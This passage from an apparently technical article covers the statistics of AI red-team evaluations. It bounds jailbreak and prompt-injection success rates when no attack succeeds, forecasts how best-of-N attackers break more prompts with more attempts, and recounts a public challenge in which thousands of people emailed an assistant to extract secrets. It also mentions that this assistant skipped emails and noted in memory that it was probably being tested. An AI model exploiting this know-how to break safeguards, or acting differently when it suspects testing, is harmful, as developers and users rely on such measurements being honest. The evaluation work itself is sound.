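The three intervals after the Poisson one have impossible lower limits, since a rate can't be negative and a model that has produced 20 successes can't have a rate of zero. Their upper limits are also suspect. The bootstrap's upper limit is 11% only because a few resamples include the strong prompt three times or more, and 35% of resamples leave it out.

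The last four intervals are more believable, with upper limits between 19% and 26%. Both Bayesian rows use a prior under which every mean rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and this raises the results. They differ only in the prior on α + β, and that difference moves the upper limit by about seven points. With so few prompts, an evaluator should report the prior along with the interval and show how the interval changes under another reasonable prior.

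If the estimate of ρ is right, another 4,500 attempts on the same ten prompts would raise the number of effective attempts only from 34 to 35.5. Adding ten new prompts with 50 attempts each would double it to 68 with only 500 more attempts.

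## Bounding the rate when no attack has succeeded

When every attempt fails, the widened intervals and bootstrap intervals described above shrink to a single point at zero. An evaluator can still get an upper bound by finding the highest true rate at which a run with no successes would still be plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose N independent attempts each succeed with probability μ. The chance that they all fail is (1 − μ)^N. The 95% upper bound is the μ that makes this chance exactly 5%:

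μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If the rate were any higher, the red team would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − μ)^N = 0.05 gives N ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When μ is small, ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ, so the bound is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After ten failed attacks, the exact bound is 25.9% and the rule of three gives 30%, but after 100 they are 2.95% and 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule to check reports of operations without complications when the reports cover more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug-safety staff use the rule to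 bound the risk of side effects that nobody in a trial had.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to sets of harmful prompts. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of showing no successes on this set, and cutting that chance to 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts. But Kaur also argues against dismissing such results, since a model with a true rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of showing no successes on 520 prompts.

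A Bayesian evaluator gets similar bounds, though the prior matters more than usual. A flat prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, again gives a bound of about 3/N. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when there is no prior information, puts more weight near zero and gives about 1.9/N. Because the bound depends on the prior, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using real prior information. It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can cause errors in later calculations. Under the flat prior, for example, the expected rate is about 1/N, so a developer who plans around the upper bound will expect about three times too many successes.

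### What clustering does to the bound

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts and all 10,000 fail. If the prompts are all alike, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If they differ, 10,000 failures are more likely at any given mean rate, so higher rates remain plausible.

Under the negative binomial model, with shape r and a mean count of m per prompt, all 100 prompts score zero with probability (1 + m/r)^(−100r). Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives

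m = r[20^(1/(100r)) − 1]

and dividing by 100 turns m into a rate per attempt. The table also gives bounds from the beta-binomial model for three values of ρ from earlier sections.

| Assumption about the prompts | 95% upper bound on the mean rate |
|---|---|
| All alike | 0.030% |
| Negative binomial, shape 0.1 | 0.035% |
| Negative binomial, shape 0.02 | 0.07% |
| Negative binomial, shape 0.01 | 0.19% |
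| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.062 | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.28 | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.63 | 0.82% |
| None | 2.95% |

The same 10,000 failures therefore support bounds that differ by a factor of almost 100. The evaluator can't use the log to choose between them, because with no successes the VMR is zero divided by zero, and every value of ρ fits the data perfectly if the mean rate is zero. The evaluator has to take ρ from earlier data or a prior.

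An estimate of ρ from earlier data may be wrong if the model has a new safeguard, because the safeguard may have changed ρ. For the altered-letter attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the bound after 10,000 failures is still about 0.03% if the safeguard cuts every request's success rate by the same large factor, but 0.19% if it blocks most requests completely and leaves the rest as they were. For the ADV-LLM attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the two bounds are 0.03% and 1.2%. An evaluator who has seen no successes can't tell which kind of safeguard they are testing, so it is safer to assume the second kind.

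The design effect describes the variance of the ASR, not the chance of seeing no successes, so dividing the 10,000 attempts by it and then applying the rule of three gives only a rough bound. With a ρ of 0.28, this shortcut leaves 348 effective attempts and a bound of 0.86%, nearly three times the beta-binomial figure. Kaur calls the shortcut a "first-order heuristic" and recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

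### A bound with no assumption about the prompts

The last row of the table holds for any distribution of success probabilities, provided the prompts are independent random draws. To see why, let w be the share of prompts that would break within n attempts, which is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^n. The probability that none of the K sampled prompts breaks is (1 − w)^K, so the exact formula above gives a 95% upper bound on w of 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

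The remaining step is to find the largest mean rate μ that is compatible with a given w. For a single prompt, the ratio of its contribution to μ to its contribution to w is

θ / [1 − (1 − θ)^n]

Write u for 1 − θ. Since 1 − u^n = (1 − u)(1 + u + … + u^(n−1)), the ratio equals 1/(1 + u + … + u^(n−1)). It is about 1/n for a prompt that hardly ever works, rises steadily with θ, and reaches 1 when θ = 1. So μ can never exceed w, and with repeated attempts the two are equal only if every prompt always works or never works. The bound on the mean rate is therefore

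μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

The bound does not depend on the number of attempts per prompt. With 100 prompts it is 2.95%, whether the red team tries each prompt once or a million times. For example, if 3% of prompts always work and the rest never do, a random sample of 100 has a 4.8% chance of including none that work, and repeating those 100 will never produce a success. Lowering the assumption-free bound to 1% takes 299 prompts.

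Some of the published logs described earlier come fairly close to this behavior. An evaluator who has good reason to believe that no prompt works on more than 20% of attempts can lower the bound from 2.95% to 0.59%, because the ratio is then at most 0.2. Such a reason is hard to find in a log without successes.

### What repeated attempts add

Repeated attempts still support a stronger claim, because the 2.95% bound applies to w as well as μ. After 100 failures on each of 100 random prompts, the red team can say that at most 2.95% of prompts would break within 100 attempts. With one attempt per prompt, the same bound would apply only to a single attempt.

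Repeats also help when the tested prompts are the only ones that matter, as with a list of known jailbreaks. The chance that every attempt fails is the product of (1 − θ)^n over the prompts. Because a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, this product is at most (1 − μ)^(nK), where μ is the mean rate on the list. Applying the rule of three to all 10,000 attempts therefore gives a valid upper bound of 0.03% on μ, however much the prompts differ.

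The bound for an individual prompt depends only on the attempts made with that prompt. A tested prompt with a success probability above 2.95% would succeed at least once in 100 attempts more than 95% of the time. Every prompt failed all 100 attempts, so the red team can be 95% confident that none of them has a success probability above 2.95%.

The 2.95% bound is too low for the 99 failing prompts in the concentrated log from the first section, where one prompt succeeded. The evaluator singles out those prompts after seeing the results, and if 100 prompts each had a 2.95% chance of success per attempt, about five of them would fail all 100 attempts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes this as a common problem in fields that need bounds on many unseen events at once. A simple correction, dividing the 5% error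 rate by the number of prompts, raises the bound on each failing prompt to 7.3%.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a 2026 public test of Fiu, an email assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 using the agent software OpenClaw. Fiu had access to a file of secrets and a short set of instructions never to reveal them. Anyone could email it to try to get the secrets out. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, an unusually large number for a test in which no attack succeeded.

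If each email was an independent attempt, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But the emails came in clusters. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if one was hopeless, the others probably were too. Treating each sender as one independent draw gives a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the share of such senders who would get through. That may still be too low, since people on the same forum tend to try the same things. If all the emails were versions of 50 basic ideas, and those ideas were a random sample of what attackers might try, the bound without further assumptions would be about 6%.

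Some of the emails were also not fair tests of Fiu. Fiu first processed emails in batches, and Irarrázaval found that a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it suspicious of the rest. He later gave each email a fresh context. In an interim post, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), he reports that Fiu began skipping emails after a few hundred attacks and that he had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. If only half the emails were fair tests, the simplest bound doubles to 0.1%.

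Even the most cautious of these figures applies only to the attacks people sent. The challenge page, hackmyclaw (2026), allowed attacks only by email and banned mass sending. It told entrants that Fiu would normally reply only if an attack worked, so they had little chance to learn from failures. According to the interim post, most attacks were single emails, and a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with Fiu would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. The result therefore supports a low bound for one-off emails from volunteers to this model with these instructions, but no bound for adaptive attacks, other routes or other models.

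Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, though he suspects that a smaller model would have done worse. Willison (2026) agrees that the leading developers' training against it seems to work. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

It would have helped to send the same emails to an assistant known to be vulnerable. Kaur calls this a positive control and shows why it matters. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If it instead breaks 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. If the emails to Fiu would have failed against any assistant, their failure is no evidence of how vulnerable Fiu is.

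### Failure-free testing in reliability engineering

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have argued about clean test results for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that it fails at a constant unknown rate λ and start from a flat prior, under which every value of λ is equally plausible. After the test, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives

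t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives only even odds of surviving the next thousand. By the same reasoning, someone who has no other information and treats all 6,000 emails as independent should give about even odds that another 6,000 of the same kind would all fail.

Strong confidence after a short test has to come mostly from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to be 50% sure that a program will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. One prior that leads to this result puts the chance at 45.8% before the test, and the test raises it to 50%.

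Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to directly test a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, which is 1.14 million years of testing with a single copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Red teams face an easier task because they can run thousands of attempts in parallel and usually aim for less extreme rates.

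Both calculations assume a constant failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the related assumption that tests are independent. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes only the beliefs an assessor can justify and finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least support to the safety claim. In their model, if test results are perfectly correlated, a program with failure probability x passes n tests with probability 1 − x, the same as for a single test. Repeated attempts with one prompt behave the same way if that prompt always works or never works.

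One application is to a nuclear protection system with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor assigns a 5% probability to the test results being positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system meets the target rises at first, then falls towards zero.

In a simplified example, more failed attempts can make an evaluator less confident that a model's success rate is low. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and that attempts are independent. The evaluator gives the other 5% to the possibility that attempts are so alike that they all succeed or all fail, with a 1% chance that they all succeed. After 10,000 failed attempts, the evaluator should still be about 95% sure of the lower rate. This falls to 88% after 100,000 and to less than 0.1% after a million. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, at least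 one of a million independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so the most likely explanation is that the attempts were all alike.

This collapse depends on the evaluator ruling out a success rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary work, allowing for the possibility that a program has no faults brought the results much closer to those for independent tests. An evaluator can reasonably believe that a small, well-checked program might have no faults, but that belief is harder to defend for a language model, given how often red teams eventually find a jailbreak.

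In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review two kinds of reply to the 1993 arguments. Some practitioners rejected any use of probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Others accepted that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rates and concluded that regulators were right to certify software without such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini answer that probability is the natural way to express uncertainty, and that it is useful to learn that the grounds for confidence are weak. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while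 another notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt is now about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. For a red team, the oracle is the judge. If the judge misses half of all real successes, 10,000 independent attempts with no reported success support an upper bound of 0.06% on the success rate instead of 0.03%.

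## Predicting what a persistent attacker achieves

Once some attacks have succeeded, an evaluator can estimate how many more prompts would break if an attacker kept trying. ASR@N, the share of prompts broken within N attempts, is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over the prompts if attempts on the same prompt are independent. Attackers can often make far more attempts than a red team, so the evaluator usually has to predict ASR@N for an N larger than any in the log.

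### Two shortcuts with opposite errors

The simplest prediction puts the pooled success rate into the formula for a single prompt, which gives 1 − (1 − μ)^N. This is too high whenever prompts differ. To see why, write f(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)^N. For N of at least 2, the second derivative of f is −N(N − 1)(1 − θ)^(N − 2), which is never positive. The curve therefore bends downwards and never rises above its tangents. The tangent at the mean rate μ gives

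f(θ) ≤ f(μ) + f′(μ)(θ − μ)

Now average both sides over the prompts. The differences θ − μ average to zero, which leaves

ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^N

The inequality is a case of Jensen's, and its two sides are equal only if all prompts have the same θ. Easy prompts cause the gap because every success on them raises the mean rate, but each prompt counts as broken only once.

The opposite shortcut calculates f separately for each prompt from its observed success rate, then averages the results. This tends to give too low an answer, again by Jensen's inequality. The observed rate varies randomly around the true θ, and because f is concave, its average over that variation is below f(θ). Most of the underestimate comes from prompts that have not worked yet, because an observed rate of zero gives a prediction of zero. For example, a prompt with a 0.1% chance of working per attempt will usually fail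 in all of its first 100 attempts. Its predicted chance of working within 1,000 attempts is then 0%, but the true chance is 63%.

If N is no larger than the number of attempts per prompt, the evaluator can estimate ASR@N without either shortcut. If a prompt succeeded k times in n attempts, the chance that N of those attempts, picked at random, include no success is C(n − k, N)/C(n, N). Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over the prompts gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@N.

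The table shows the results of all three methods for the ten-prompt log, in which seven prompts never worked and the other three worked 1, 2 and 17 times in 50 attempts each. The last column uses a beta distribution with the log's mean rate of 4% and its estimated ρ of 0.28 (α ≈ 0.10, β ≈ 2.47).

| Attempts per prompt | Pooled rate | Each prompt's own rate | Unbiased estimate | Beta distribution |
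|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 87% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 30% | none | 47% |

Three of the ten prompts broke within 50 attempts, so the pooled rate's prediction is already far off. Predictions from each prompt's own rate do better at first, but they can hardly rise above 30%, however large N becomes, because they leave out the seven prompts without a success. The beta distribution allows for some of those seven to break later, but its prediction of 47% is little more than a guess because it is based on only ten prompts.

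### Published rates by number of attempts

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests, and some cards give success rates for several numbers of attempts. For the card on Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic had the security company Gray Swan measure how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance, the last two would be 38% and 99%. (The card has one chart for prompt injections hidden in external data and another that adds direct attacks, and The Decoder does not specify which it quotes.)

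In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic uses a newer prompt injection benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The last column below is calculated from the rate for one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
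| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The last row is approximate because a rate published as 0.2% could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

The Opus 5 card also reports tests against adaptive attackers. For each kind of task, it gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These results are for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

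| Task | Attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Broken, if all were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (58%) | 100% |
| Computer use | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Computer use | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) | 100% |
| Browser use | 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
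| Browser use | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 98% |

Opus 5's computer-use result is almost as lopsided as the concentrated log. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, so the VMR is about 15. A developer could fix much of the measured problem by studying that scenario, although 14 scenarios are too few to show how common such weak spots are.

The share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios can also move in opposite directions. In the coding test, a safeguard that inspects incoming material cut the share of successful attempts on Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they show why a card should give both figures. Attacks succeeded more often against an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards,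 a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every scenario had the same 17.8% success rate per attempt, practically all of them would have broken by then.

The comparison with a common rate assumes that attempts on the same scenario are independent, which adaptive attempts are not. Even attackers who learn nothing from their failures can exceed the upper limit it gives by never repeating an attack. Suppose that exactly one of ten attacks works on each prompt. An attacker who picks at random each time breaks 65% of prompts within ten attempts, but one who works through the list breaks all of them. Without independence, the only general upper limit on ASR@N is N times the average success rate per attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol at 15 attempts, that limit is 47%.

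### How exponential decay becomes a power law

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability θ, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially with N. Yet in several published experiments, the share of prompts still unbroken fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

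In a simple case, the prompts' success probabilities, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after N attempts is the integral of (1 − θ)^N from 0 to 1, which is 1/(N + 1). This leaves 10% of prompts after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A prompt with θ = 0.5 would stay unbroken through 9 attempts only 0.2% of the time. The remaining prompts mostly have a θ of about 1/N or less, so they are harder to break as N grows.

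More generally, suppose that the density of θ near zero is Cθ^(b − 1) for some positive constants C and b. For large N only small values of θ matter, and for these (1 − θ)^N is close to e^(−Nθ). The unbroken share is then

1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ Cθ^(b − 1) e^(−Nθ) dθ ≈ CΓ(b) N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Ten times as many attempts divide the unbroken share by 10^b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: if the unbroken share follows a power law, the density of θ must have this form near zero. (They state both results for −log(ASR@N), which is nearly the same as the unbroken share once most prompts have broken.)

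They checked the explanation on existing data from language models solving 128 maths problems and from attacks on several models with 159 HarmBench requests. On each problem or request, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected, while the average over all of them usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its unbroken share fell faster than any power law, because every request had broken within the number of attempts allowed and no group of very hard requests remained to slow the decline.

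An evaluator can learn very little about the exponent b from an average success rate. To forecast what happens after thousands of attempts, the evaluator needs to know about the prompts that have hardly ever worked.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, whose fitted distributions gave us the earlier VMRs, turns this into a three-step forecasting method called SABER.

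1. Make n attempts on each of K prompts and count the successes, k₁ to k_K.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable under the beta-binomial model. Leaving out constants, this means maximising the log-likelihood Σ log B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − K log B(α, β).
3. Use the fitted distribution to predict ASR@N.

For the last step, multiply the beta density by (1 − θ)^N and integrate. The result is exact:

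1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

For large N this approaches [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α), so the exponent b is α. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 makes the approximation much more accurate when N is small or β is large.

The preferred version starts from the ASR@n that the red team actually measured and uses the model only for the extrapolation:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

For the altered-letter attack on Llama-3.1-8B, α is 0.81 and the fitted distribution gives an ASR@100 of about 81.5%. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share, 18.5%, by 10^(−0.81), or 0.155, which leaves 2.9%. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 97.1%, and the measured value was 97.6%. This anchored formula no longer contains β, and it partly corrects for misfit when the beta shape is wrong.

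To test the method, the researchers predicted ASR@1000 from a random sample of 100 of their 10,000 attempts per request. They repeated this five times for each of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The anchored forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for forecasts that used each request's own observed rate. Four of the twelve combinations, all judged by HarmBench's classifier, show the range of results.

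| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1000 | Each request's own rate | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Altered letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Altered letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The 12-point error is easy to beat. The pooled rate predicts an ASR@1000 of practically 100% in all twelve combinations, and this would have been off by only 8.1 points on average because most of the measured values were above 90%. SABER's error is still much smaller. But the test covers attacks that break most requests within 1,000 attempts, and it is unclear how well the method would work where only a few percent ever break. Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were also too low, which is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than being too high.

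The exponent can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the altered letters had a lower success rate per attempt than ADV-LLM but a higher α (0.37 versus 0.16), and they overtook it at 15 attempts. The paper says a small α means fast growth in risk, but its formula implies the opposite. Halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, about 2.4 times for an α of 0.81 and 76 times for 0.16.

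Solving the anchored formula for N gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to break a chosen share of requests. From 200 attempts per request, the researchers predicted that altering letters would break 95% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B within 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. In two other cases they predicted 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 320 and 223. These errors are larger than those for ASR@N because the curve is nearly flat at that success rate, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the number of attempts.

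### How to divide the attempts

Forecasting ASR@N takes repeated attempts on each prompt, but not many. With 10,000 attempts in total and true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4, the researchers found that the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts.

Few red teams have 1,000 distinct requests, so the researchers also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among the 159 requests they had, or a subset of them. With roughly 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each, and 2.15 points for all 159 with 50 each. With roughly 800 attempts, the error was lowest for 80 requests with ten attempts each, at 2.98 points. It was 3.42 points for all 159 with five each, about the same as for 40 with 20 each. It therefore makes sense to use as many requests as possible while giving each at least ten attempts.

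If prompts get different numbers of attempts, the forecast has no single ASR@n to anchor it. The evaluator can still fit the beta-binomial by using each prompt's own number of attempts in place of n, then calculate ASR@N from the fitted α and β alone. In the researchers' test with uneven numbers of attempts, this was 0.8 points more accurate than anchoring at predicting ASR@200 from an average of 50 attempts per prompt.

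The paper's confidence interval for the anchored forecast accounts for error in α but treats the measured ASR@n as exact. This is reasonable for a fixed list of prompts with many attempts each, but for new prompts it omits a large source of error, which is the random choice of prompts in the sample. In the ADV-LLM row of the table, sampling 159 requests would add a standard error of roughly 2.6 points to the forecast, even if α were known perfectly.

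### When the beta distribution fits badly

The researchers tested how well a beta distribution described the counts. Nine of the twelve combinations passed at the 5% level, one was marginal and two clearly failed. The researchers attribute the failures to borderline p-values or to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always worked. The clear failures had forecast errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, but the marginal case had the largest error, 6.1 points. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, because the forecast depends on requests with very low success rates, and 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a θ of 1 in 1,000 from a θ of zero.

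The limit of ASR@N depends on whether some prompts can never break. Under any beta distribution, every prompt breaks eventually, so ASR@N approaches 100%. The paper also describes a version in which a share π of prompts can never break, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π.

The table shows how much the prediction depends on this choice. It compares the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 with three simple models, all of which match the 4.7% rate for one attempt.

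| Assumption about the scenarios | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 33.6% | 63% | |
| All alike | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta distribution, matched at 100 attempts | 27.5% | 63% | 84% |
| 63% break with a 7.5% chance per attempt, the rest never | 34% | 63% | 63% |

The model with unbreakable scenarios fits all three published rates almost exactly, and no beta distribution does. Three averages are too few to establish that model, and the scenarios it treats as unbreakable may only resist the attacks in this benchmark, so a new attack might break them. Still, an evaluator who relied on the beta distribution would expect another 900 attempts per scenario to break a further 21% of scenarios, while the better-fitting model predicts none.

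An evaluator can check for this kind of failure by using part of their own log to predict the rest. For example, a beta distribution matched to the Opus 4.5 rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a rate of about 85% at 100 attempts, but the published rate was 63%. Because this forecast is off by 22 points at 100 attempts, it shouldn't be extended to larger numbers of attempts.

### Sampling the hardest prompts first

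Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a beta-binomial model to the counts but collect them differently. Once a prompt has clearly worked, more attempts on it add little, because it will succeed within a few dozen attempts whether its θ is 25% or 75%. They therefore give each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the prompt with the fewest attempts.

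A calculation for a simpler estimator supports this. If the evaluator knew each prompt's success probability θ, the best number of test attempts on a prompt for forecasting the result of N attempts would be proportional to √[θ(1 − θ)^(2N − 1)]. This is largest at θ = 1/(2N), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts should concentrate on prompts that work about once in 2,000 tries.

Choosing prompts by their earlier results does not bias the likelihood. The choice depends only on results already in the log, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not contain α or β. It does distort the pooled ASR, because the hardest prompts get the most attempts. An evaluator who uses this method should instead calculate the mean rate from the fitted distribution, as α/(α + β).

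The older approach is to fit a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that they vary in precision. On real data, the extended lines often gave success rates above 100%. The method Schaeffer and colleagues had used to fit the distribution of θ gave rates that were too low for large N.

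Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods using logs of 10,000 attempts at each programming problem, maths problem or harmful request. They fitted each method to a small part of a log and used it to predict success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their own method was the most accurate across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

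It is less clear how much of the gain comes from sampling the hardest prompts first. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate that effect in the real data. In one simulation with 64 prompts and only 256 attempts in total, this strategy cut the typical error at 1,000 attempts from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points. But the simulated success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the model was correct by construction. The strategy helped most when there were a few very hard prompts among many easy ones. It made little difference when most prompts were hard, because dividing attempts equally already gives hard prompts most of them.

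The method assumes that θ stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. Kazdan and colleagues also note that they cannot measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000 from their logs, and that developers of leading models need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the study covers.

### Disputes over the power law

Two papers from 2026 question whether the power law continues at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it held for unmodified requests, but that some attacks made the unbroken share fall exponentially after a while. Their explanation is that a strong attack gives even the most resistant prompt some minimum chance of breaking, θ_min. The unbroken share is then proportional to

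N^(−b) (1 − θ_min)^N

If θ_min is 0.1%, the second factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. A red team that stopped at 100 attempts would see almost only the power law and would badly underestimate the success of an attacker who made 10,000. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential fall in a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

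*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) explains the exponential fall differently. With a finite list of prompts, the unbroken share is an average of finitely many exponentials. After enough attempts, the hardest prompt dominates that average, so the curve must become exponential even if the wider population of prompts follows some other law. In Biroli's data, larger random subsets of the prompts followed the common curve for longer before leaving it. An evaluator can run the same check by varying the number of prompts. If the bend moves to larger N as the list grows, it comes from the size of the list, because a θ_min that holds for the whole population would leave the bend in place.

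Biroli also argues that the exponent changes even before the bend. In this model, the logarithm of θ is roughly normally distributed across prompts, so prompts with extremely small θ are rarer than under any beta distribution. As a result, the effective exponent keeps growing, roughly in proportion to log N. In one experiment with 400 harmful requests, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

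Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share of requests that would survive 10,000. For two open-weight Qwen models, the predicted share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. The main results relied on a lenient judge. When people checked one model's responses, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, which was right 79% of the time, Biroli's model still predicted better than the beta distribution. The language models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and most experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which ordinary users can't do.

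*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another curve, a saturating exponential, for how success grows with the attacker's compute. It rises quickly and then levels off, much like the curve from the model above in which some scenarios break at one common rate and the rest never do.

These alternatives pull a beta forecast in opposite directions. If very hard prompts are rarer than the beta distribution implies, as in Biroli's model, the true ASR@N will be higher than the forecast. If some prompts can't break, it will be lower. Extrapolating by a factor of ten has worked reasonably well where researchers could check it, but beyond that an evaluator should give the results of several models that fit the log. (Forecasts of the single worst prompt depend on the opposite end of the distribution, where θ is large.)

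### Survival curves for attempts to first success

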